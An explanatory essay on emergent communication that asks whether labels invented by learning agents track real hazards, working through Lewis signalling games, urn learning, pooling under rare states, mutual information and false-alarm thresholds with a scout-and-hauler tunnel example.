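# Do the labels that AI agents invent among themselves track real hazards?

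## What an emergent label is, and what it means for one to be grounded in a hazard

An emergent label is a symbol, code or word that artificial agents came to use through learning or interaction, without a designer assigning it. An agent here is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it, such as a small neural network, a robot's controller or a large language model. Agents that have to solve a task together and can pass messages often settle into regular ways of using those messages, and an outside observer then has to work out what the messages stand for. The study of this process is called emergent communication, or emergent language. *Emergent Language* (Peters, Waubert de Puiseau and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 181 publications, defines its subject as communication that develops among artificial agents through interaction, "without being explicitly pre-programmed".

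Some emergent labels look like warnings. For example, a team of robots may come to send a particular code whenever it is about to avoid a place. The code may track a danger there, something that happened to accompany the danger during training, or nothing about the place at all. An observer can't tell which just from seeing the robots use the code consistently. Direct evidence on whether such labels track hazards comes mostly from games, simulations and robot arenas, which limits what we can conclude about systems in everyday use.

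### One round, step by step

Most experiments descend from the signalling game, which the philosopher David Lewis described in 1969. In this game, a sender sees the state of the world and sends a signal, and a receiver sees only the signal and acts. Boldt and Mortensen (2024), in *A Review of the Applications of Deep Learning-Based Emergent Communication*, describe a common version in which both agents are neural networks. The sender receives an object as a list of numbers and produces a message, usually a string of symbols from a fixed alphabet. The receiver gets the message and a handful of candidate objects, and must pick out the one the sender saw from the distractors. Both agents then receive a reward that depends on whether the choice was correct, and training uses the reward to adjust both networks.

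The usual training method is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns mainly from a reward that depends on whether it succeeds at a task. The system tries actions, and training makes those that led to reward more likely and the others less likely.

The messages mean nothing at first. Suppose the sender happens to emit symbol 7 on seeing a dog, and the receiver happens to choose the dog. The reward makes both choices slightly more likely next time, and over many rounds such accidents can develop into a code. *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era* (Lazaridou and Baroni, 2020) describes an early experiment with photographs from about 500 categories. The sender saw two photographs, one marked as the target, and sent a single symbol. The receiver saw the same two in random order and had to point to the target. Success in the game was the only training signal, so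 any use of the symbols that led to correct pointing received the same reward.

### The scout and the hauler

The same arrangement can describe a danger. A scout sees a tunnel and sends A or B to a hauler, who cannot see the tunnel and must either enter it or stay out. The tunnel holds toxic gas with probability 0.1. Entering gains G if the tunnel is clear and loses L if it holds gas, while staying out gives 0. G and L are both positive, and the scout and hauler share the result.

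| | Gas (probability 0.1) | Clear (probability 0.9) |
|---|---|---|
| Hauler enters | −L | G |
| Hauler stays out | 0 | 0 |

In training, gas always comes with a yellow haze. The haze is a proxy cue, a feature that accompanies the hazard in training but is not the hazard itself. At first, A and B have no meaning for either agent.

### Where emergent labels arise

Most of the literature is about separate agents that learn together by reinforcement learning. The kind of channel between them affects whether they count as two agents. If the sender passes a continuous vector (a list of real numbers), the error signal can flow back from the receiver through the message and into the sender. Lazaridou and Baroni point out that the pair then amounts to one large network, with the message as one of its inner layers. Discrete symbols such as A and B block that flow, so each agent learns from the reward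 alone and has no access to the other's internal states.

Components inside one AI system can also pass a learned code to each other. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, added such a code to several existing designs, including the transformer, which large language models use. Their method cuts the vector that one component would send to another into segments, and replaces each segment with the nearest entry in a codebook that all the components share. With 30 entries and 15 segments, about 10²² different messages are possible. The codebook is trained along with the rest of the network. The method adds two terms to the task error, one that pulls the chosen entry towards the segment and one that keeps the segment close to the entry. None of these terms specifies what an entry should stand for. If such a network steered a vehicle, and one entry came up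 each time before it braked, that entry would be an emergent label, just as the scout's A is. The main results of Liu and colleagues concern how well the whole network generalises to new situations, and a good score there does not establish what any single entry means.

Language-model agents start out knowing a human language, which is why Boldt and Mortensen leave the emergent properties of pre-trained models out of their review. These agents can still coin new terms. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had pairs of agents rescue a fictional alien called the Veyru. One agent, the field observer, can see and treat the symptoms but doesn't know the remedies. The other, a specialist, has the list of remedies but can't see the symptoms. Each character they send uses up one second. With 2,000 seconds available, agents running on GPT 5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 kept to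 English. With 150 seconds, and a separate channel for discussing past rounds, they often began using codes such as "@L12gA". No reward adjusted the models' weights. The conventions were stored in the record of earlier rounds and in what the agents agreed between rounds.

An agent can also adopt a code that it could not have invented. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a weaker model, developed no code in the same task. When it replaced the field observer in teams whose code Sonnet 4.6 had developed, it succeeded more often the more past rounds it could read, though still much less often than the stronger newcomers.

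The setup in *From Signals to Structure* (2026) is closer to that of the scout and the hauler. Its sender, also a language model, may use only tokens such as A and B. The sender's prompt instructs it to use the same code for the same type of object and different codes for different objects, while the receiver's prompt recommends interpretations that fit past successes. The experimenters thus ask for consistency but let the agents choose which code goes with which object.

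### Hazard, tracking and agreement

A hazard, such as the gas in the tunnel, is a state of the world that causes harm whatever the agents call it. To establish whether a hazard is present, we need a measurement that does not depend on the agents, such as a gas meter reading or, in a simulation, the variable that the program sets before the scout looks.

A label tracks a hazard if its use changes when the hazard changes and other things stay fixed. The other things must stay fixed because the label may be responding to one of them instead. For example, a dashboard lamp that lights up on summer afternoons, when the engine also tends to overheat, may be responding to the engine or to the weather. Testing it with a hot engine on a cold day would show which. Tracking doesn't require understanding, since a thermometer tracks temperature without understanding heat. It also doesn't guarantee that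 a label has any effect, since the hauler could ignore a scout's signals even if they tracked gas perfectly.

Agreement is how often agents give the same case the same label, whether or not the label is right. It can be high even if no agent examines the cases. Two inspectors who each stamp nine crates in ten "safe" at random, without opening any, will agree on 82 per cent of the crates on average (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1).

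Messages can also be useful when agents agree poorly on a code. Lazaridou and Baroni recount an experiment in which one agent received a fruit, the other received two tools, and together they had to decide which tool suited the fruit better. With messages, the agents earned more reward than they could have by relying on how useful each tool was in general. Yet they used different codes for the same meanings, depending on which agent had the fruit. Another group found that adding a third agent was enough to produce a shared code where two agents alone would develop different ones.

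### Two things that people call grounding

From here on, grounding means the connection between a label and the things in the world that agents use it for. A label is grounded in a hazard when agents use it for that hazard, rather than for a haze, a place or a habit. The term has a longer history and at least one competing meaning.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad posed the symbol grounding problem in 1990. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) retells his illustration, in which a system that knows no language has to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Looking up one string of shapes leads only to other strings, never to anything the shapes are about. People who already know Chinese can read meaning into the output, but Harnad called that meaning "parasitic on the meanings in our heads" (quoted in *An Essay concerning machine understanding*, 2024).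 He wanted to know how a system's symbols could have meaning of their own. Whether a label tracks gas is a narrower question, which a gas meter can help answer.

Harnad's solution was to tie symbols to sensory representations. Coelho Mollo and Millière object that this ties one representation to another, and the sensory representation must still be connected to the world. They count five meanings of "grounding" in the literature and argue that the grounding problem concerns referential grounding, the link between a representation and the thing it represents. By the same reasoning, showing that a warning label depends on a camera reading does not show that it depends on the danger, because the reading may depend on something else.

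Communicative grounding is the process by which people in conversation establish that they have understood each other, through checks, acknowledgements and repairs. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Susan Brennan used "grounding" in this sense in 1991. *Grounding 'Grounding' in NLP* (Chandu, Bisk and Black, 2021) found that researchers on language technology mostly use the word for linking text to data or images, and urged them to take up the conversational sense as well. The paper also describes partners who develop a private meaning for a term over a long exchange. On its account, the partners only have to agree on the meaning, which "need not be the same as the ground truth", so long as communication succeeds. That standard is sensible for a nickname but not enough for a hazard label, because agents could agree on what a gas warning means and still send the hauler into the gas.

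Communicative grounding can break down even when each agent understands the task. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had language models negotiate over shared supplies such as wood and stone. Every model could find the best joint allocation when it worked alone with full information. But pairs of Qwen 3.5 Flash agents reached it in only 43.8 per cent of rounds, and pairs of GPT-5 mini agents in 86.9 per cent, even when their goals were fully compatible. Yao and colleagues attribute the gap to trouble forming, committing to and carrying out joint plans.

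The two senses are easiest to confuse when a measure of agreement is called grounding. In *Lexical discovery in unknown environments orchestrated by Large Language Models*, Sendra-Arranz, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents invent words for synthetic pictures of alien creatures, rocks and artefacts. In each round, two agents look at the same picture and each chooses a made-up three-syllable word. The round succeeds if the words match. Populations of up to 20 agents converged on a shared vocabulary. With 20 agents and ten pictures, it took 4,572 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent on a measure called "grounding consensus". The system does connect words to images, because each agent stores a word with a numerical summary of the picture that prompted it. But the measure is calculated only from the agents' confidence in each word, so it measures agreement, and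 a high value would not be evidence that a word tracked a hazard in the scene.

### Three separate questions

Discussions of emergent labels often conflate three questions, though answering yes to one doesn't answer the others. The questions are whether the symbol is arbitrary, whether the boundary of its category is arbitrary, and whether agents' use of the label depends at all on the state of the world.

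*Is the symbol arbitrary?* In the Veyru rescue, one remedy was to sound a gentle tone near all six faces for 12 seconds, starting from the left. An Opus 4.7 team wrote this as "TONE6lg12 bell-ring", a Sonnet 4.6 team as "T1 lf gnt 12s" and a GPT 5.4 team as "@L12gA". All three codes stood for the same procedure. They were not entirely arbitrary, since each kept the number 12 and some trace of the English words "left" and "gentle". The scout's A and B are not abbreviations, and swapping them throughout would change nothing for either agent.

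*Is the boundary of the category arbitrary?* A label groups cases together, and a task may reward several groupings equally. In the photograph game, the agents could have developed a name for each of the 500 or so categories. Lazaridou and Baroni note that the agents might have needed as few as two symbols if they had compared average pixel intensity in patches of the two pictures. Those symbols would have tracked brightness, which is a real property of a photograph but has nothing to do with whether it shows a dog or a car. Similarly, one warning label could cover both gas and flooding, or thin gas and thick gas could each have their own.

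One test of grounding is whether agents' use of a label varies with the state of the world. In some negotiation and tool-choice games, agents learned to pass information through the number of turns they took before ending the conversation, regardless of what they said in those turns. A team can do well at such a task while filling the log with symbols that carry no information, and an analyst who compiled a dictionary from that log would be assigning meanings to those symbols.

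## Convention: why the symbol is arbitrary and when a warning emerges at all

The scout and the hauler would do equally well with A and B swapped, so they have to settle on one of two codes. David Lewis devised the signalling game to explain how such a choice can become a convention, a regularity that each agent follows because the others do, even though another would have worked. *Models of symbol emergence in communication* (Zubek, Korbak and Raczaszek-Leonardi, 2023) summarises his argument that once two players have a working code, it is rational for each to stick to it, even though the code is arbitrary. But agents that cannot confer must first arrive at a working code, and they sometimes fail to do so for rare dangers.

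### Two codes that earn the same

Freeborn (2025), in *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games*, gives the standard definition. A signalling game consists of a set of states S, a set of messages M and a set of acts A, together with:

- P(s), the probability of each state
- σ(m | s), the probability that the sender sends message m in state s
- ρ(a | m), the probability that the receiver performs act a on getting message m
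- u(s, a), the reward that both players get when the receiver does a in state s

The average reward is the sum of P(s) σ(m | s) ρ(a | m) u(s, a) over all states, messages and acts. The reward u depends on the state and the act but not on the message, so a message has no value of its own.

The smallest useful version has two equally likely states (gas and clear air), two messages and two acts. Both players get 1 if the hauler stays out of gas or enters a clear tunnel, and 0 otherwise. Leaving aside strategies that mix at random, the scout and the hauler have four strategies each. Their average rewards are as follows.

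| Scout | Stay out on A, enter on B | Enter on A, stay out on B | Always stay out | Always enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A for gas, B for clear | 1 | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| B for gas, A for clear | 0 | 1 | ½ | ½ |
| Always A | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |
| Always B | ½ | ½ | ½ | ½ |

The two cells that contain a 1 are the perfect codes, which Lewis called signalling systems. Swapping A and B throughout turns one into the other without changing the reward, so the choice of symbol is arbitrary. Both codes still track the gas perfectly, because changing the tunnel from clear to gas changes the signal under either one.

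The table also contains arrangements in which the signals give the hauler no information. If the scout always sends A and the hauler always enters, they earn ½, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone. This is pooling, the use of one signal for different states. If the scout picks letters at random and the hauler ignores them, neither can do better alone either. Which arrangement agents end up in depends on how they learn.

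### How a code can form by accident

In a simple model of learning, the scout has one urn for gas and one for clear air, each holding a ball marked A and a ball marked B. The hauler has an urn for each letter, holding one ball marked "enter" and one marked "stay out". In each round, the scout draws a ball from the urn for the state it sees and sends the letter on the ball. The hauler then draws from the urn for that letter and takes the action marked on the ball. If the action suits the state, each player returns its ball to its urn and adds another of the same kind. Otherwise, they only return the balls. The Philosophers' Magazine explains the same procedure with a sexton who must warn colonists whether an invasion is coming by land or by sea.

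Suppose the first success comes when there is gas, the scout sends A and the hauler stays out. The scout will now send A in gas with probability 2/3. This chance success also makes B more likely than A to become the signal for clear air, even though no clear round has succeeded yet. The scout still sends each letter half the time when the air is clear, but the hauler now enters with probability only 1/3 on A, compared with 1/2 on B. A clear round therefore succeeds through A with probability 1/6 and through B with probability 1/4.

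Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues (2009), in *Learning to signal*, proved that this process always leads to a perfect code when the two states are equally likely. With probability 1, the share of successful rounds tends to 100 per cent, and each of the two codes emerges with probability ½. The proof follows a quantity Q. Take all the balls in the scout's two urns, and write gA for the share that are A balls in the gas urn, cB for the share that are B balls in the clear-air urn, and so on. Then

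Q = gA × cB − gB × cA

Q is zero exactly when the scout sends A equally often in both states, in which case the letters carry no information. Argiento and colleagues showed that when Q is above or below zero, learning on average moves it further in the same direction. The early draws determine the initial direction.

In Barrett's *Numerical Simulations of the Lewis Signaling Game* (2006), pairs typically succeeded more than 99.9 per cent of the time after a million rounds. Three of 1,000 runs were still below 80 per cent at that point, though they too eventually approached a perfect code.

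The replicator dynamics describe a population instead of a pair. Each strategy i has a share xᵢ of the population, and the share grows if the strategy earns more than average:

rate of change of xᵢ = xᵢ × (fᵢ − f̄)

Here fᵢ is the average payoff of strategy i against the current population, and f̄ is the average over everyone. The equation can describe reproduction or agents copying whatever works. In a population that pools, everyone earns ½. A few newcomers who share a perfect code also earn ½ with the natives, but they earn 1 with each other, so their share grows. Skyrms (2010), in *Evolution in Lewis Signaling Games*, reports that with two equally likely states, almost every starting mix of strategies ends in a signalling system. He had once called the emergence of meaning "a moral certainty", but he withdraws the claim in the same chapter because the result depends on there being only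 two states, both equally likely.

### When one state is rare

Hazards are usually absent more often than they are present. Skyrms considers a common state that occurs 90 per cent of the time and a rare one that occurs 10 per cent of the time. Receivers who always do the act for the common state get an average payoff of 0.9 without any information. Suppose half the senders always send one signal, the other half always send the other, and a few receivers begin to respond to the signals. Because the signals are uninformative, these receivers do the right act only half the time and average 0.5. If the states were equally likely, they would do no worse than receivers who ignored the signals, who would also average 0.5. Here they average 0.4 less, so they die out before there are enough informative senders.

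A population can therefore end up in a signalling system or in pooling, depending on where it starts, and pooling becomes more likely as the states' probabilities become more unequal. Occasional mutation, or experimentation, helps populations escape pooling, up to a point. Skyrms cites a calculation by Josef Hofbauer and Simon Huttegger showing that when senders and receivers mutate at the same small rate, pooling is unstable if the more common state's probability is below a threshold between 0.78 and 0.79. Above the threshold, pooling attracts nearby populations. If receivers mutate twice as often as senders, pooling is unstable whatever the probabilities. Populations also escape pooling more easily if agents meet their own kind more often than chance, because users of a new code then benefit from it. In an example with state probabilities of 0.2 and 0.8, Skyrms finds that the most resistant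 pooling mix gives way once this bias reaches about 0.45, on a scale from 0 (random meetings) to 1 (meeting only one's own kind).

Skyrms points out that pooling does less harm the rarer the neglected state is, but this assumes that all mistakes are equally harmful. He adds that predators may be rare "but it does not pay to disregard them", and that high stakes can make up for low probability. We can use the tunnel case to work out how far they do.

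### What a warning is worth

Let p be the probability of gas. As before, entering a clear tunnel gains G, entering gas loses L, and staying out gives 0. With a perfect warning, the hauler enters only clear tunnels and earns (1 − p)G on average. Without a warning, the hauler must do the same thing every time. Always entering earns (1 − p)G − pL, and always staying out earns 0. The value of the warning is the difference between (1 − p)G and the better of these two:

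value = (1 − p)G − max(0, (1 − p)G − pL) = min(pL, (1 − p)G)

With p = 0.1 and G = 1, the figures are these.

| Loss L | Always enter | Always stay out | Perfect warning | Value of the warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 9 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 20 | −1.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | −9.1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If gas is only mildly harmful, the pair loses little by ignoring it. A warning becomes more valuable as L rises to 9, where always entering and always staying out are equally good. Above 9, always staying out is the better fixed action, and the value of a warning stops rising. A hauler who never enters is already safe from gas, so a signal can help only by identifying clear tunnels. The useful message is then "this one is clear". Robot colonies have likewise differed in what they signal, with some settling on food and others on poison.

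A valuable warning may still fail to emerge. A hauler who never enters gets 0 in every round, whatever the scout sends, so the scout has no incentive to distinguish gas from clear air. If L is 20 and the scout sends letters at random, a hauler who enters on one of the letters will enter half the time and earn ½ × (0.9 − 2) = −0.55 on average. If L is 1, the hauler enters by default, and staying out on one of the letters would halve its average earnings from 0.8 to 0.4. In both cases the pair would gain from a code, but the hauler loses if it starts responding to the letters before the scout uses them consistently.

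The threshold of 0.78 to 0.79 roughly indicates when this trap holds. Adding L to both outcomes in the gas state changes neither agent's preferences, and it turns the tunnel into a game in which the right act earns L in gas and G in clear air. Average payoffs then depend on each state's probability times its stakes, which is pL for gas and (1 − p)G for clear air. With L = 1, clear air accounts for 90 per cent of the total, as the common state does in Skyrms's example, and pooling on "enter" is an attractor. With L = 20, gas accounts for 2 / 2.9, or 69 per cent, and pooling is unstable, so a population that experiments a little should develop a warning. With L = 100, gas accounts for 92 per cent and pooling is an attractor again, this time on "stay out". By this estimate, a warning emerges reliably only if L is between about 2.5 and 32. Raising the penalty for a disaster is therefore not a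 dependable way to get agents to develop a warning about it, though these limits assume small, equal mutation rates and would differ for agents that learn in some other way.

### More than two states

When a mine has more than one hazard, the agents can fail in a new way, even if all states are equally likely. Suppose the tunnel can be clear, gassy or flooded, and each state calls for a different act. Three signals are enough to distinguish the three states, but the agents may use one signal for both gas and flooding and the other two interchangeably for clear air. They then succeed in 2/3 of rounds, compared with 1/3 by chance and all rounds with a perfect code. Skyrms calls this partial pooling, and he reports that it occurred in 4.7 per cent of simulations of the replicator dynamics with three states.

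Several proofs confirm that evolution can lead to imperfect signaling, as it did in the simulations. *Evolution and the Explanation of Meaning* (Huttegger, 2007) showed that partial communication can evolve with positive probability. *Why evolution does not always lead to an optimal signaling system* (Pawlowitsch, 2008) showed that the replicator dynamics can become trapped where two signals stand for one event or two events share one signal. *Evolutionary Stability of Games with Costly Signaling* (Jäger) found that some range of starting points leads to suboptimal equilibria when signals have costs and events differ in probability.

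Urn learning has the same weakness. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, studied it for any number of equally likely states and any number of signals. The expected reward rises on average and converges with probability 1, but not necessarily to the maximum. If we draw a line between each state and each signal that the agents keep using for it, the lines form separate clusters. Hu and colleagues proved that any pattern in which each cluster has a single state or a single signal can be the final one. These patterns include perfect codes, but also codes with synonyms and codes in which several states share a signal. One of their example patterns earns 80 per cent of the maximum reward.

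Barrett used simulations to measure how often such failures happen. He counted a run as a failure if the agents were succeeding in less than 80 per cent of rounds after a million rounds. That happened in 9.6 per cent of runs with three states, 21.9 per cent with four and 59.4 per cent with eight. Longer training barely helped. With four states, 19 out of 100 runs were still failing after 100 million rounds.

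Unequal probabilities made matters much worse. Barrett ran the three-state game 100 times for each of five distributions.

| Probabilities of the three states | Runs that approached a perfect code |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 92% |
| 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 | 69% |
| 0.25, 0.25, 0.5 | 42% |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.6 | 12% |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 0% |

The last row resembles a mine with two rare hazards. In 63 of those 100 runs, the agents reached a success rate of about 0.9. In the other 37, they reached about 0.8, which they could also have reached by always doing the act for the common state. The success rate alone might therefore make a team at 0.8 seem to be communicating fairly well.

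Some changes to the game make failure less likely. With three equally likely states, adding a fourth signal cut the failure rate from 12 to 1.5 per cent in 200 runs, and with a fifth signal Barrett saw no failures. However, the extra signals led the agents to develop synonyms. Removing a ball after each failure, as well as adding one after each success, raised the proportion of successful four-state runs from 78.1 to 99.2 per cent, because it let the agents forget bad habits. Removing two balls per failure lowered it to 76 per cent, because the punishment then interfered with learning what worked.

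*Dynamics in atomic signaling games* (Fox, Touri and Shamma, 2013) gives a more optimistic result for finite populations. In its model, agents usually imitate the most successful member of the population and occasionally mutate to a nearby strategy. If mutations are rare enough, in the long run the population spends almost all its time agreeing on one of the most efficient codes. But it drifts from one efficient code to another, so a letter that means gas at one time may mean clear air at another, even though the letters go on tracking the gas. An observer using an early dictionary would then misread the warnings. The payoffs are also calculated as if every object were equally likely, so the result doesn't remove the difficulty with rare hazards.

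### Conventions in populations of neural networks

The agents in these models have a short list of states and a few urns or strategies. Neural networks can develop conventions about photographs without starting from a list of states. In *Cultural Evolution Drives the Emergence of Conventions in Neural Emergent Communication*, Toquebiau, Botoko Ekila and colleagues (2026) trained populations of agents on a referential game, in which the listener must pick out the item the speaker is referring to. Both agents see the same scene of two to ten items, and the speaker can choose from 100 symbols.

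Each agent speaks in some rounds and listens in others, using the same network for both. The speaker chooses a symbol by comparing how well each one fits the target with how well it fits the other items. After a success, the speaker becomes more likely to use that symbol again. The listener learns which item was the target and becomes more likely to use the symbol it just heard when it speaks. No agent has access to another's internal states.

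To find out whether a population has a shared convention, Toquebiau and colleagues measure what they call population coherence. They show all N agents the same scene with the same target and count how many agents utter each symbol w. If that number is u(w), then

coherence = sum over all symbols of u(w) × (u(w) − 1), divided by N × (N − 1)

Coherence is the probability that two agents drawn at random say the same symbol. If eight out of ten scouts say A and two say B, coherence is (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / 90, or about 0.64.

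Toquebiau and colleagues compared their populations with others in which half the agents only spoke and the other half only listened. Each population had ten agents and trained for two million rounds.

| Pictures | Success, both roles | Coherence, both roles | Success, fixed roles | Coherence, fixed roles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour patches | 99.1% | 93.2% | 97.4% | 5.8% |
| Objects in everyday scenes | 99.6% | 94.1% | 97.9% | 1.6% |
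| Celebrity faces | 97.4% | 82.7% | 88.5% | 13.8% |
| Everyday scenes | 96.5% | 81.9% | 82.6% | 10.1% |

With fixed roles, the agents mostly succeeded without a common language, because each listener learned every speaker's private code. The fixed-role populations did not use imitation, but that explains little of the gap, since adding imitation raised coherence on the faces only from 13.8 to 18.9 per cent. Alternating roles also worked in a population of 1,000 agents, which reached 95.9 per cent success and 92 per cent coherence on the objects in everyday scenes.

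A shared convention also made a code easier to learn. Toquebiau and colleagues trained populations of 100 agents on the colour patches, with different strengths of imitation, until they reached 95 per cent success. They then added a newcomer that had to learn to understand the others. The newcomer needed about 10,000 rounds on average to reach 95 per cent success in populations trained without imitation, and fewer than 5,000 in those trained with the strongest imitation. The more widely shared codes had fewer symbols to learn, and the agents used each one more consistently.

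Neither ease of learning nor coherence shows whether a code is right. Coherence measures how well speakers agree with each other, not whether their symbols match the world. When Toquebiau and colleagues allowed only two symbols for the celebrity faces, coherence was above 90 per cent, but listeners found the right face among ten only 19.8 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent by guessing. In another variant, speakers ignored the other items in the scene when choosing a symbol. Adding imitation to that variant consistently led agents to use a single symbol for everything, and success fell to chance.

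Agents can also communicate well when they rarely use the same symbol for the same thing. In *From Grunts to Grammar*, Piriyajitakonkij, Pan and colleagues (2025) placed two agents on a grid with two items that had different scores. Each agent could see only one item's score, and both had to pick up the more valuable item at the same moment. At each step they could send one of four messages. Pairs that had trained together succeeded in 98.7 per cent of episodes, but an agent paired with a copy of itself succeeded in only 6.5 per cent. Each agent had learned to understand its partner's code while sending messages in a different one, so it couldn't understand its own messages.

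Adding a third agent to the training population raised agents' success when paired with copies of themselves to 94.4 per cent, and letting them train with copies raised it to 96.8 per cent. Piriyajitakonkij and colleagues also found that a simple statistical classifier could predict the items' positions and scores better than chance from the messages of agents trained in threes. Unlike measuring coherence, this check compares the messages with facts that the simulation sets independently of the agents.

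## How much a label says about a danger: information, false alarms and proxy cues

The classifier that predicted the items' positions and scores from the agents' messages showed that those messages carried some information about the world. Mutual information measures how much. It is the average number of bits by which knowing the label reduces uncertainty about the state of the world, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University give the formula, which for states S and messages M is

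I(S; M) = sum over all s and m of P(s, m) × log₂ [P(s, m) / (P(s) × P(m))]

P(s, m) is the probability that state s and message m occur together. The fraction divides this by the probability that they would occur together if they were independent. If the message is independent of the state, the fraction is 1 for every pair, its logarithm is 0, and the message doesn't help predict the state.

In the tunnel, gas has probability 0.1. Suppose the scout always sends A for gas and B for clear air. Only two pairs ever occur. Gas with A has probability 0.1 and a fraction of 0.1 / (0.1 × 0.1) = 10. Clear air with B has probability 0.9 and a fraction of 0.9 / (0.9 × 0.9) = 1.11. So

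I = 0.1 × log₂ 10 + 0.9 × log₂ 1.11 = 0.332 + 0.137 = 0.469 bits

If gas is present in one tunnel in ten, a label can carry at most 0.469 bits of information about it. The maximum is below one bit because the hauler already knew that gas was unlikely. If gas were present in only 1 per cent of tunnels, even a perfect label would carry just 0.081 bits. We therefore need to compare a label's information with the maximum before judging the label poor. The number of bits also doesn't measure how serious the danger is, since it would be the same whether the gas caused a headache or death.

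### The content of one signal

Mutual information is an average over all the signals that a sender might send. Skyrms (2008), in *Signals*, measures the information in a particular signal by how far it changes the probabilities of the states. His informational content, as Godfrey-Smith (2012), in *Review of Brian Skyrms' Signals*, sets it out, is a list with one entry for each state:

log₂ (probability of the state given the signal / probability of the state beforehand)

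With the perfect code, A raises the probability of gas from 0.1 to 1, so its entry for gas is log₂ 10 = 3.32 bits. B raises the probability of clear air from 0.9 to 1, so its entry for clear air is log₂ (1 / 0.9) = 0.152 bits. Each signal's other entry is minus infinity, because the signal rules that state out. The quantity of information in a signal is the average of its entries, each weighted by the state's probability given the signal. A state that the signal rules out adds nothing, so the warning, A, carries 3.32 bits and the all-clear, B, carries 0.152 bits. The scout sends A in a tenth of the tunnels and B in the rest, so the average over both signals is again 0.469 bits, the mutual information.

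A signal can carry a lot of information without helping anyone. Skyrms points out that information can be at its maximum even when the receiver always takes the wrong action. If the hauler entered on A and stayed out on B, the letters would still carry 0.469 bits about gas, but the pair would lose L every time there was gas and gain nothing when there was none. Lewis had put coordination first, and Zubek and colleagues complain that Skyrms's approach makes it easy to treat signalling as nothing more than transmitting information. By their count, "coordination" appears 138 times in Lewis's 1969 book and 7 times in Skyrms's 2010 book, while "information" appears 11 times in Lewis's and 358 times in Skyrms's.

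Godfrey-Smith makes a different objection, that a receiver needs to know how probable gas is now and gains nothing from also knowing how much the probability has changed. A signal that makes gas 16 times as likely could raise its probability from 1 per cent to 16 per cent, or from 0.01 per cent to 0.16 per cent. The entry for gas is 4 bits in both cases, but the hauler may have good reason to turn back in the first case and go on in the second. He suggests that we could instead treat the content as the list of probabilities after the signal, though he doubts that we need to choose a single definition.

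### A good warning that is usually false

A label can track a hazard imperfectly, and when the hazard is rare, most of its warnings may be false. Suppose that 1 per cent of tunnels contain gas, and that the scout sends A in 95 per cent of the tunnels with gas and 5 per cent of the clear ones. In 10,000 tunnels, we would expect these numbers.

| | Gas | Clear | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scout sends A | 95 | 495 | 590 |
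| Scout sends B | 5 | 9,405 | 9,410 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 warnings (about 16 per cent) are true. The label still depends on the gas, since a tunnel with gas is 19 times as likely to get a warning as a clear one. The label carries 0.037 bits of information about gas, a little under half of the maximum.

Counting correct labels would be misleading here. The scout is right in 9,500 tunnels, or 95 per cent, but a scout that always sent B would be right in 99 per cent, even though its labels would carry no information.

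The false warnings also mislead the hauler less than the misses do. Godfrey-Smith proposes measuring how far a signal is from the truth on a given occasion as minus log₂ of the actual state's probability given the signal. This distance is zero when the signal makes the truth certain, and it has no upper limit. A false alarm from this scout is 0.25 bits from the truth, because a hauler who knows the figures still thinks clear air is more likely than gas. A miss is 10.9 bits from the truth, because after a B the hauler gives gas a probability of only 5 in 9,410.

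### When a doubtful warning is worth heeding

Let q be the probability of gas once the hauler has heard the signal. Entering earns (1 − q)G − qL on average, and staying out earns 0. Staying out is better when

qL > (1 − q)G, which means q > G / (G + L)

With G = 1 and L = 20, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8 per cent. After a warning, the probability of gas is 16 per cent, so the hauler should turn back, even though the tunnel will usually have no gas. A hauler that always entered would gain an average of 0.99 − 0.2 = 0.79 per tunnel. One that heeded the warnings would average 0.93, and one with perfect warnings would average 0.99.

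Whether a label is useful depends on the stakes. It changes what the hauler should do only when L is between about 5.2 and 1,881, though it is equally well grounded at every value of L. Below that range, the hauler should enter even after a warning. Above it, the hauler should stay out even after an all-clear, because missed hazards would do too much harm.

Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses the same reasoning to explain why the body's defences, such as anxiety, cough and fever, so often respond when nothing is wrong. In his example, fleeing from a noise uses 100 calories, and a lion attack does harm equivalent to losing 10,000. If fleeing gives complete protection, an animal should flee whenever the probability of a lion exceeds 100 / 10,000, or 1 per cent. Nesse concludes that 99 per cent of such responses will be false alarms and still be normal. That rate applies only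 to noises right at the threshold. If the animal also heard more lion-like noises, a smaller share of its responses would be false alarms.

His rule is to respond when the probability of danger exceeds the loss from responding divided by the loss from failing to respond to a real danger. We can apply it to the tunnel by measuring every outcome as a shortfall from the gain of a clear passage. The shortfall is G for staying out and G + L for entering gas, so the threshold is again G / (G + L).

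The hauler makes this decision in the tunnel, but the scout could make it instead by sending A whenever its own evidence puts the probability of gas above the threshold. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls*, which models animals that listen to the alarms of other species, assumes that a caller flees and calls at once, so it treats the two as a single decision. Our scout only calls, but it shares the hauler's payoff, so the same threshold suits it. If L rises from 1 to 20, the threshold falls from 1/2 to 1/21, and a scout with the same eyesight should warn on much weaker evidence. An increase in false alarms after such a change would not show that the label had stopped tracking the gas. Nesse notes that better evidence, which makes danger easier to tell from its absence, can lower the proportion of false alarms without any loss of safety.

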